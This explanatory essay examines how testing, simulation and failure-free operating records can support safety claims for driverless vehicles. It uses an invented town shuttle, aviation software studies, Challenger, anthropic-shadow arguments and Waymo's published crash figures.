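Scenario-based testing is far better at finding the hand-signal fault because it runs a rare situation 100 times, when ordinary driving would probably not include it even once. It is worse at finding the other fault because it gives a very common situation only 100 runs instead of 1,200. That second fault is also much more dangerous overall, since it would cause 600 failures per million trips, compared with five for the hand-signal fault.

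Developers can still estimate a failure rate from scenario tests if they know how often each logical scenario occurs and how its parameters vary on the road. They estimate the failure rate within each logical scenario, with importance sampling if necessary, and combine these rates using the formula for the overall failure rate $F$.

### Checking a simulator against the road

Before developers can apply a failure rate from simulation to the road, they have to show that the simulator is realistic in the respects that affect safety. Simulated rain can look right to a person and still scatter a sensor's laser pulses incorrectly, so engineers also compare how the driving software responds to real and simulated versions of the same input.

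Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the failure rate on the road with the failure rate in simulation. In their invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The testers want 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but they can claim only 83 per cent. They double the simulated scenarios to 4,000, observe 102 near misses, and reach 91 per cent. They then improve the simulator, which now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, and their confidence just exceeds 95 per cent.

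Zhao and colleagues run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and estimate a near-miss rate of 2.83 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 2.69 to 2.98. This range describes only the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are compatible with a real rate from about 1.8 to 5.0 per cent, and more simulation can't narrow that range unless there are other reasons to trust the simulator. Zhao and colleagues recognise this and want developers to add evidence about the quality of the physical models and of the simulator's development, but they leave the method for combining all this evidence to future work.

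This comparison is almost useless for crashes. If crashes happen once per million trips, 500 road trips would almost certainly contain none, which would match the results of a faulty simulator in which crashes are impossible.

Two rates can also match because a simulator's errors cancel out. It might produce too many near misses with cyclists and too few in heavy rain. Zhao and colleagues add that some errors matter more than others. A real hazard that the simulator misses could kill someone, while a simulated failure that would never happen on the road wastes time.

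The shuttle's developers would learn more from matched tests. They could flood a test track to several depths, run the same concrete scenarios in simulation, and compare when the shuttle detects the water, when it brakes and where it stops. They should include both scenarios that the shuttle failed in simulation and scenarios that it passed. The passes are especially important because developers usually investigate simulated crashes anyway but have no reason to recheck simulated successes.

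### World models and events no car has recorded

In most driving simulators, engineers build the scenes by hand or reconstruct them from recorded drives. A *world model* is a neural network that learns to predict how a scene will develop and how the vehicle's actions will change it. Waymo announced one for its robotaxis in *The Waymo World Model* (2026). It is based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, which learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo adapted it to generate both camera images and the data a vehicle would get from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

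Engineers can change a generated scene by writing instructions, rearranging the road and traffic, or making the vehicle take a different action. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. Developers can now test how the software responds to events like these before a car has recorded one.

Generated scenes are most useful for finding failures. If the shuttle drove straight into generated floodwater, its developers would have cheaply found a possible weakness, which they could then check on a track. They could also vary the scene, as they would a staged flood, to find out what triggers the mistake.

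A success in a generated flood is weaker evidence, because the developers have to know that the generated flood resembles a real one. If no car has recorded such a flood, they have no sensor data to compare it with. Internet videos show what floodwater looks like but contain no lidar measurements, so the model has to extrapolate from other scenes, which don't determine how floodwater would reflect the laser pulses. The videos may not show how deep the water is either.

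Developers may also train the driving software and the world model on the same recordings, in which case both may lack the same details. The software will then seem to perform well because the simulation omits what it handles poorly. Tests on data from another source, such as a track or a different fleet, can reveal this.

Engineers can't use a world model to estimate how often unrecorded events happen either. They can generate 10,000 simulated floods in an afternoon, but they choose that number, so it doesn't measure how often floods occur.

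### Deciding when to stop

Developers can always generate another scenario, so they need a rule for when they have tested enough. Zhao and colleagues argue that current scenario-based testing has no satisfactory rule. A team can reach 100 per cent coverage and still not know the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all its safety measures. They propose basing the decision to stop on how much residual risk the assessors will accept. They measure this risk as the probability that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. They present their models as proofs of concept and leave open how to estimate the real mix of scenarios as roads and roadworks change.

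Betschinske and colleagues describe a more definite procedure, based on an example in ISO 21448. It concerns automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision if the car brakes for no reason. The developers use traffic statistics to find how often human drivers have rear-end collisions and require unintended braking to be no more frequent than that. If $A$ is the acceptable rate per kilometre and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that a system with a worse rate passes the test, the car must drive

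$$\tau=\frac{-\ln\alpha}{A}$$

kilometres without braking unintentionally. With an illustrative limit of one event per million kilometres and an $\alpha$ of 5 per cent, the distance is about 3 million kilometres.

The calculation treats every unintended braking as a collision, which is too strict. If only one in 100 leads to a collision, the developers can accept 100 times as many and need to drive only 30,000 kilometres. This reduction depends on the one-in-100 figure, which may differ between systems. Betschinske and colleagues note that the usual calculation also ignores the uncertainty in such figures.

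Another way to reduce the driving is to separate how often a hazard arises from how often the system fails when it does. The shuttle met 50 contradictory hand signals in a million trips. Allowing for chance, its developers can be 97.5 per cent confident that the true frequency is below 66 per million trips. Suppose they then stage 368 encounters that match the variety of real ones, and the shuttle handles them all. They can be 97.5 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 100. The probabilities of error add up to at most 5 per cent, so with 95 per cent confidence, hand signals cause less than

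$$\frac{66}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{0.66}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

failures per trip. To show the same thing by ordinary driving alone, the shuttle would need about 4.5 million trips without a failure at hand signals.

This works only if the staged encounters are similar enough to real ones. If the actors on the test track all wear clean high-visibility jackets and make textbook gestures, the 368 successes provide little evidence of how the vehicle would handle a worker in a dark coat who waves with a coffee cup in one hand.

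Betschinske and colleagues rate ten ways to reduce road testing, and stress that the ratings are their own judgement. They consider simulated driving not yet ready to replace road driving, and give scenario-based testing a middling rating for both validity and readiness. They rate splitting a risk into frequency and response more highly, but it works only for hazards that someone has already named. Testers can't stage an unforeseen situation, so they can look for one only by exploring simulations or driving on real roads. Of the two, only road driving also shows how often such situations arise.

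## What a run without failures supports

Road driving also produces the simplest kind of safety evidence, a long record with no failures, such as the town shuttle's 1,000,000 trips without an injury. An assessor can use such a record to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

### The rule of three

If the shuttle fails with probability $p$ on each trip, independently of every other trip, the chance that it completes $n$ trips without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The assessor looks for the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

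$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If $p$ were higher than $3/n$, a run this long without failures would have been less than 5 per cent likely, so $3/n$ is the 95 per cent upper bound on $p$.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended it to doctors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) discusses one of their examples, which involves a contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on a scan. If none of 167 patients reacts badly to it, the true rate of bad reactions could still be as high as 1.8 per cent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues gave the same advice to surgeons reporting keyhole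 operations with no deaths or complications. They recommended using the rule for more than 30 patients.

The rule gives the shuttle three very different results:

| Claim about | Failure-free trials | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All trips on the route | 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |
| Contradictory hand signals | 50 | 5.8% |
| Flooded underpass | 0 | 100% |

For 50 trials, the approximation gives 6 per cent and the exact formula gives 5.8 per cent. A single injury in the million trips would have raised the overall bound from 3 to 4.7 per million. With no trials, the record is compatible with any failure rate, including one where the shuttle drives into the water every time.

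To support the earlier claim that the shuttle injures someone at fewer than 1 in 1,000 contradictory hand signals, an assessor would need 2,995 encounters without a failure. At 50 encounters per million trips, that would take about 60 million trips.

The 95 per cent means that a shuttle with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the shuttle's failure rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the first trip.

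### Moving and combining the bounds

Hand signals contradict the light on one trip in 20,000. If the shuttle fails at 5.8 per cent of them, the worst rate compatible with the record, they cause

$$\frac{1}{20{,}000}\times 0.058=\frac{2.9}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

failures per trip, which is just within the overall bound. Now the operator moves the shuttle to a town with ten times as many of these encounters, one in every 2,000 trips. The bound for each encounter is still 5.8 per cent, but the worst-case contribution of hand signals rises tenfold to 29 failures per million trips. The overall bound of 3 per million no longer applies, although the software is the same and the record is still perfect.

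*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that calculating a bound for every situation and adding them up compounds the pessimism. If the developers divided the million trips into 20 equally common situations, each would have 50,000 failure-free trips and a bound of 60 per million. Weighted by frequency, the 20 bounds add up to 60 per million trips, although the same record supports a bound of 3 per million when the assessor treats it as a whole. Failure rates could be near their upper bounds in one or two situations, but if they were in all 20, a million trips without a failure would be extremely unlikely.

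Upper bounds can also mislead people who are choosing between options. Suppose the town's old bus injures someone on 10 trips per million, and a new shuttle has completed 10,000 trips without an injury. The shuttle's bound is 300 per million, so a council that treated the bound as an estimate would keep the bus, even if engineers had good evidence that the shuttle was safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative" in such decisions, by including all the available evidence and its uncertainty. That is reasonable advice when the other evidence is good, but if it is poor, the bound is safer from optimistic guesses because it uses only the trip record.

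### The cost of demonstrating very low failure rates

The rule of three becomes discouraging when the acceptable failure rate is tiny. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They also note that the system is only one of many on board.

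They calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate such a rate. An observer with no prior opinion about the software who sees it run for some time without failure should give even odds that it will run for at least as long again. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer needs to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. A prior opinion can make up for missing test time only if it is very strong. An observer who wants even odds of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before testing that the software will run for a million hours.

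Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take over 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also considered whether developers could save time by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each bug is rarer than the one before, so it takes longer to find, and removing it improves the software less. Littlewood and Strigini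 saw the same pattern in tests of a command-and-control system. At the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times.

These results apply to systems that must act many times a second. Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes ten inputs a second. They found that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Many quick tests can therefore support a strong claim about a decision that arises rarely.

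In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is realistic and detects failures. They also argued that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They rejected a common reading of their original paper, that this limit is a fixed figure such as 1 in 10,000.

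Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

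Fleets have grown since then. The nearly 3,900 robotaxis that Waymo recalled in June 2026 could cover 275 million miles in about four months at the same pace, and 8.8 billion in about ten years. But a company can't run thousands of cars without passengers or public exposure just to decide whether to release them, and a death or a substantial software change would restart the calculation. The benchmark for injuries is much easier to meet. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a rate that a fleet could match with about 4 million injury-free miles.

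### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor usually knows something about a system before its first trip, such as how carefully engineers checked it. *Bayesian inference* combines this knowledge with the record. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that expresses the initial belief, and then gives more weight to the rates that make the record more likely.

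The difficulty is choosing the prior. A *uniform* prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After $r$ trips without a failure, it gives the following chance of completing $n$ more:

$$\frac{r+1}{r+n+1}$$

For the shuttle's next million trips, this is almost exactly 50 per cent, much as Littlewood and Strigini found. But the *Jeffreys prior*, another standard way to express ignorance, gives 71 per cent from the same record. With no failures to learn from, the answer depends heavily on the choice of prior, which the assessor can't justify.

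*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids that choice. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the idea in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only the beliefs the evidence can support, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the most pessimistic result.

Take an assessor who is willing to state one number, the probability $t$ that the shuttle has no relevant fault, meaning no flaw that could ever cause the kind of failure in the claim. If it has no such fault, it will survive any number of trips. If it does have one, it fails with some unknown probability $q$ on each trip. The chance of a clean record over $r$ trips is then $t+(1-t)(1-q)^r$, and the chance of surviving $n$ more trips, given that record, is

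$$\frac{t+(1-t)(1-q)^{r+n}}{t+(1-t)(1-q)^{r}}$$

The assessor doesn't know $q$, so the next step is to find the value that makes this fraction smallest. That value lies between the extremes, because with a very high $q$ the shuttle would almost certainly have failed already, and with a very low $q$ it will probably survive the next run as well. For a million past trips, a million future ones and $t=0.9$, the worst value is about 0.72 failures per million trips, and the chance of surviving the future trips is 97.4 per cent. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) proves that no more complicated belief about $q$ can give a lower result.

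When the future run is as long as the past one, the minimum is simply $2\sqrt t/(1+\sqrt t)$. The table gives the guaranteed chance of survival for three levels of initial belief:

| Belief that there is no relevant fault | As many trips again | Ten times as many | Any number of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 50% |
| 10% | 48.1% | 15.7% | 10% |

The last column is the same as the first, because a long enough future will expose any fault. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this minimum to explain how aircraft certification works. Most of the confidence comes from the belief that careful development left no fault, and failure-free flights protect against that belief being wrong. They reckon that the thousand or so test flights before approval look too few to give that protection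 over a lifetime of 100 million flights or more, but are enough for a small fleet's first months in service.

An assessor who can't believe that a car is perfect can start from a weaker belief. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) start with some confidence that the car has met its engineering goal, which they set at a hundred times safer than human drivers. They then calculate how many miles without a death would give 95 per cent confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. This takes 69 million miles if the initial confidence is 90 per cent, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, and 476 million if it is 10 per cent. No amount of driving supports a claim that the failure rate is below the engineering goal, because the assessor has expressed no belief about how far below it the true rate might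 be.

The same method shows how little the shuttle's 50 hand-signal encounters add to an assessor's confidence. An assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the shuttle fails at no more than 1 in 100,000 of these signals. After 50 successes, the assessor can be 90.4 per cent confident that it fails at fewer than 1 in 1,000. A reader who saw only "90.4 per cent confidence, based on operational experience" would not know that the experience added only 0.4 percentage points.

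### Where the initial belief could come from

For conventional software, the most direct source is a track record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest finding out what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops the same idea. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of requirements would ever fail because of a flaw those requirements were supposed to prevent.

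A short track record supports only modest confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ past projects, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After eight successes out of eight, that probability is 90 per cent. This assumes the observer knows that all eight succeeded, but a system that has never failed may still contain a fault too rare to have shown up. The new project also has to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between software projects. In 2011 they complained that the industry still collected little evidence on how often its recommended practices worked.

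A learned driving system as a whole seems unlikely to earn a high $t$. Salako and Zhao (2022) say in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that nobody can expect such software to be free of faults, given the complexity of the task and the deaths that have already occurred. A network that reads camera images will misread some of them, and engineers can't inspect its parameters to find out which. A good training score doesn't help either, because a shuttle that drives into floods can still score perfectly on dry trips.

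A high $t$ is more plausible for a simple part that limits what the learned system can do. Zhao, Salako and colleagues point to safety subsystems that stop a vehicle and don't rely on machine learning, so engineers can check them by conventional methods. If a float switch at the entrance to the underpass cuts power to the shuttle's motor whenever the water is too deep, an assessor might defend a 90 per cent belief that the switch and its wiring contain no design fault. This belief would support a claim about driving into deep water, but not one about hand signals.

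The belief must also cover the conditions of future use. If the shuttle's only fault is that it drives into floods, $q$ is zero on dry trips, and even a million of them would not reveal the fault. The formula assumes that $q$ is the same for past and future trips, so it no longer applies once the underpass begins to flood.

### Trials that resemble one another

The calculations so far assume independent trials. The shuttle's 50 encounters with hand signals are unlikely to be independent, because roadworks last for days. If the encounters came from five sets of roadworks, and at each one the same worker made the same gestures in the same place ten times, the shuttle may in effect have passed only five tests. Five independent successes give an upper bound of 45 per cent on the failure rate, compared with 5.8 per cent for fifty.

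Salako and Zhao studied what happens when an assessor suspects that the results of successive runs are connected. Their model has two unknowns, the probability $x$ that any given run fails and the probability $\lambda$ that a failure follows a failure. The two are equal if runs are independent, and $\lambda$ is larger if failures cluster. In the extreme case, every run repeats the result of the one before, so a million successes are no more informative than one.

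In one example, an assessor is 75 per cent confident that a safety system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim only that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. Confidence in that claim rises with each successful test if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, but if the assessor has any suspicion that results cluster, it rises for a while and then falls.

A long run of tests without a failure can be a reason to doubt the tests. A good system that fails on 1 in 100,000 independent demands has only a 0.7 per cent chance of passing 500,000 tests in a row. A system that fails ten times as often, but whose later results all repeat the first, has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing them all. After that many successes, a problem with the tests is therefore a more likely explanation than a good system. The tests may all be easy, or the test equipment may miss failures.

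The effect is less severe if the system might have no faults, because a faultless system passes every test. An assessor who is 70 per cent confident that the system is faultless, and puts a 10 per cent probability on clustering, would never have to lower the claim, but their confidence would level off at 87.5 per cent. Salako and Zhao also found cases in which a few isolated failures eventually lead to more confidence than none, because a failure followed by successes is evidence that results don't simply repeat.

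The calculation uses the worst belief consistent with the assessor's statements, so it doesn't mean that a real assessor should become alarmed at the 500,000th success. The practical lesson is to vary the trials. For the shuttle, ten encounters at each of 50 roadworks would be far more informative than 500 at one.

### Records that leave out the type of failure

A log of successes and failures may fail to establish other things besides independence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a component that monitors a driverless car and decides whether to intervene. The component can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger. Some logs record which kind of failure occurred, and others record only that there was a failure.

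As long as there are no failures, assessors with detailed records need the same number of correct decisions as assessors with coarse records to reach 95 per cent confidence in the same claim.

After one failure, the level of detail in the record can determine whether an assessor is ever able to regain confidence. Salako and Muhammad's assessors begin 90 per cent confident that the component is wrong less than once in about 9 billion decisions. They also accept that no component is perfect, so its total failure rate can't be below some tiny minimum. An assessor with a coarse record can regain 95 per cent confidence after enough further successes, but one with a detailed record and the same starting beliefs can't, however many successes follow.

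The assessor's starting beliefs leave open how a good component would fail. A good component might only miss dangers and never raise a false alarm. In that case, a false alarm in the log would show that this component isn't a good one. An assessor who sees only "one failure" can't draw that conclusion, and so becomes too confident. Detailed records are more useful if the assessor can also justify a minimum rate for each type of failure, because a finite number of successes then restores confidence.

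The shuttle's operators should therefore record what happened at each hand signal. Driving through the worker's stop signal and stopping at a go signal are different failures, and evidence about one may reveal little about the other.

### Carrying a record into new conditions

Safety standards have long accepted a good operating history as evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues cite "proven in use" arguments in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and EN 50129, a standard for railway signalling. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

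Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise these rules because, when conditions change, assessors in practice either accept the whole record or discard it. The managers of Ariane 5 accepted the whole record of Ariane 4. Discarding it would have wasted the evidence about everything the two rockets shared.

They propose a middle course for cases in which the new conditions are probably no worse than the old ones. In their example, a car has driven through autumn and winter without a failure and is about to drive in spring and summer, when adverse scenarios are less common. The assessor states three beliefs:

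- With 80 per cent confidence, the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- With 80 per cent confidence, the same is true in summer.
- With 90 per cent confidence, its failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter.

The claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the reported confidence in this claim is at least 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9 per cent. Those winter scenarios are calculated to replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving is calculated to add less and less, because the result also depends on how sure the assessor is that summer is no worse than winter.

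The exchange rate is plausible, but the confidence figures appear to be too high for a method that promises the worst case. An assessor could hold the following beliefs, which satisfy all three conditions:

| Probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Every scenario | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | None | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
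| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |

With these beliefs, confidence in the claim is 82.7 per cent without the winter record and 84.7 per cent with it. Both figures are below the supposed minimums. The paper omits its proof for lack of space, so an assessor should recalculate the bound before relying on it.

The approach also requires a good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse. The shuttle's operator would have no such reason when moving to a town with ten times as many contradictory hand signals. The operator would do better to keep the evidence about each encounter and recalculate how much the encounters contribute, which works for every situation in the old town's record.

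### Staged deployment

If no feasible test can justify a lifetime of use, an operator can ask for permission to run a few vehicles for a short time. Rushby and colleagues say aviation already works this way. When an aircraft type enters service, certifiers need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly during the first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet will be larger. Salako and Muhammad report that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed a version for driverless vehicles, called "confidence bootstrapping", which uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much further operation each safe period justifies.

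Suppose the shuttle had begun with 10,000 failure-free trips on a closed copy of the route and a 90 per cent belief that it had no relevant fault. The operator could then have planned stages like this:

| Stage | Failure-free trips so far | Trips in this stage | Guaranteed chance of no failure in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 97.4% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 97.4% |
| 3 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 97.4% |
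| … | … | … | … |
| 7 | 640,000 | 640,000 | 97.4% |

Approving all 1.27 million trips at the start would have guaranteed only a 90.4 per cent chance of no failure. A more cautious operator could make each stage a tenth as long as the record so far, which would raise the guarantee for each stage to 99.6 per cent but require many more stages.

With staging, a fairly frequent fault will probably show up while only a few vehicles are running, and the town can then withdraw them. A very rare fault may stay hidden until the fleet is large. Staging does not make the shuttle itself any safer, because any fault it has is present in every stage and is just as likely to injure someone eventually.

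The first failure ends this kind of argument, because the assessor can no longer believe that the shuttle has no relevant fault. The developers can repair the fault, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a worse one, and that testing can rule this out only with another long run without failures. Routine software updates raise the same problem. An operator who updates the shuttle every month and counts all its trips as one record assumes that no update made it worse.

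The stages must also include the conditions the claim covers. If the first three run from May to August, the shuttle may complete 70,000 more trips without encountering ice or a flood, and the fourth stage will start in autumn with twice as many trips and no evidence about either. The operator could close the underpass in heavy rain until tests with staged floods have provided evidence of how the shuttle handles them.

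Passengers and other road users bear the risk in every stage, including the first, when the evidence is weakest. Littlewood and Strigini thought regulators might reasonably accept a less demanding standard early in a system's life, provided they openly presented this as a political decision about acceptable risk and didn't overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

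## Judging whether the absence of observed harm is evidence

The calculations for a run without failures assume that every failure would appear in the record. But a record can also be clean because the dangerous situation never arose, because the system's mistakes happened to hurt nobody, or because nobody wrote the injuries down. To judge how strongly a clean record supports a claim of safety, an assessor has to ask how likely that record would have been if the system were unsafe.

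### The likelihood ratio

In a 2009 paper, *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, the philosopher Elliott Sober used a standard rule to examine the slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. Under this rule, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how strongly it does so. By this rule, the slogan is false as a general principle. If a recorded injury would count against the shuttle's safety, the lack of one must count in its favour, though perhaps only negligibly.

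For a clean record, the ratio is

$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(\text{no recorded harm}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{no recorded harm}\mid\text{unsafe})}\approx\frac{1}{(1-m\,h\,r)^n}$$

The top is close to 1, because a safe system rarely harms anyone. On the bottom, $n$ is the number of times the situation occurred, $m$ is the chance that an unsafe system makes a mistake in it, $h$ is the chance that a mistake causes harm, and $r$ is the chance that someone records the harm. The assessor chooses $m$ by deciding what rate of mistakes would make the system unsafe. The other three have to be checked:

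- Did the situation occur?
- Would a mistake have caused harm?
- Would anyone have seen and recorded the harm?

If the answer to any of these questions is a definite no, the ratio is 1 and the clean record is not evidence of safety.

The town shuttle has met 50 hand signals that contradicted the traffic light. Suppose an unsafe shuttle would disobey one in ten of them and a safe one would obey them all. Suppose also that one in 20 of these mistakes injures someone, and that the operator hears about 90 per cent of injuries. The table compares three clean records:

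| Record | $n$ | $m$ | $h$ | $r$ | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reported injuries at hand signals | 50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.25 |
| No disobeyed hand signals, checked on video | 50 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 194 |
| No reported injuries in a flooded underpass | 0 | Any | Any | Any | 1 |

In the second row, a disobeyed signal counts as the harm, so $h$ is 1. Both records come from the same 50 encounters, but an assessor who started with even odds would be 56 per cent confident that the shuttle is safe at hand signals after seeing only the first record, and 99.5 per cent confident after seeing only the second.

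Sober illustrates the third check with an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. If a net can't hold fish shorter than ten inches, a catch of long fish is no evidence that the lake has no short ones. A collision log can miss harm in the same way. If the shuttle brakes for no reason and two cars behind it crash into each other without touching it, the shuttle's log may show an uneventful trip.

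### The space shuttle *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The shuttle programme had flown 24 times before without losing a crew.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79 per cent chance that all 24 flights would succeed. The successes therefore favoured management's figure by a ratio of only 1.27 to 1, although the two estimates differed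 by a factor of 1,000.

Feynman compared relying on past flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. A player survives the first shot five times out of six with one bullet in six chambers, and always with an empty gun, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the empty gun is 1.2.

The earlier flights had also produced warnings. Hot gas had eroded O-rings several times, once to a third of the ring's radius. Because an experiment had suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage went three times as deep, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman argued that erosion was "not something from which safety can be inferred", because the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all and nobody could explain why they sometimes did.

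The commission also found that people looking for a link with cold weather had made the mistake of comparing only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no obvious pattern. With the undamaged flights included, the pattern was clear, since all four of the coldest launches had damaged rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. *Challenger* took off in colder weather than any of these earlier flights.

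### Records that only survivors can keep

Some disasters would have destroyed anyone who might have recorded them. *Anthropic Shadow*, a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, describes this problem for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and other events that could end humanity. Estimates of how often such events happen may be too low if they are based on Earth's past, because Earth is a planet on which observers survived.

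If a catastrophe struck 500 of 1,000 planets and killed everyone on 450 of them, observers would survive on 550 planets, and only 50 of those would have a catastrophe in their past. The survivors would estimate the frequency of catastrophe at about 9 per cent, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

Critics accept the selection effect but dispute what survivors should conclude from a clean history. If survivors take their existence for granted, a clean history is 1.1 times as likely on a safe planet, which never has catastrophes, as on one of these dangerous planets (100 per cent against 91). If they count their survival as part of the evidence, it is twice as likely (100 per cent against 50). In a 2023 essay, *SSA Rejects Anthropic Shadow, Too*, Jessica Taylor argued that survival is evidence of lower risk under both of the main theories of how to reason from one's own existence. The critics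 seem right that survival can count as evidence. A prisoner who survives a firing squad, another of Sober's examples, could never have observed the opposite outcome but has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

This dispute doesn't affect the evidence about a town shuttle, since its assessor would still be there after a crash. But the company that built the shuttle might not be. Suppose 100 companies each build a shuttle that injures someone three times per million trips, and each has to close after its first injury. About five of them will complete a million trips without an injury by luck alone. A council that hears only from the companies still in business will see five perfect records, and by the rule of three each looks fairly good. The 95 that closed are also evidence about the survivors, because they show how this kind of shuttle usually performs.

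### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have driven much farther than the invented shuttle, and much of their record is public. Waymo reports on its safety website that they covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95 per cent less frequent than the human benchmark for the same areas. The published figures imply three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

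Three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles is strong evidence of fewer such crashes overall. Even allowing for chance, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 0.029 per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21. The company analyses its own record, but it uses crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, publishes the data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed papers.

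The evidence is less even from city to city. Three areas had no serious-injury crashes:

| Area | Miles driven | 95 per cent upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Chance of no crashes at the benchmark rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 | 15% |

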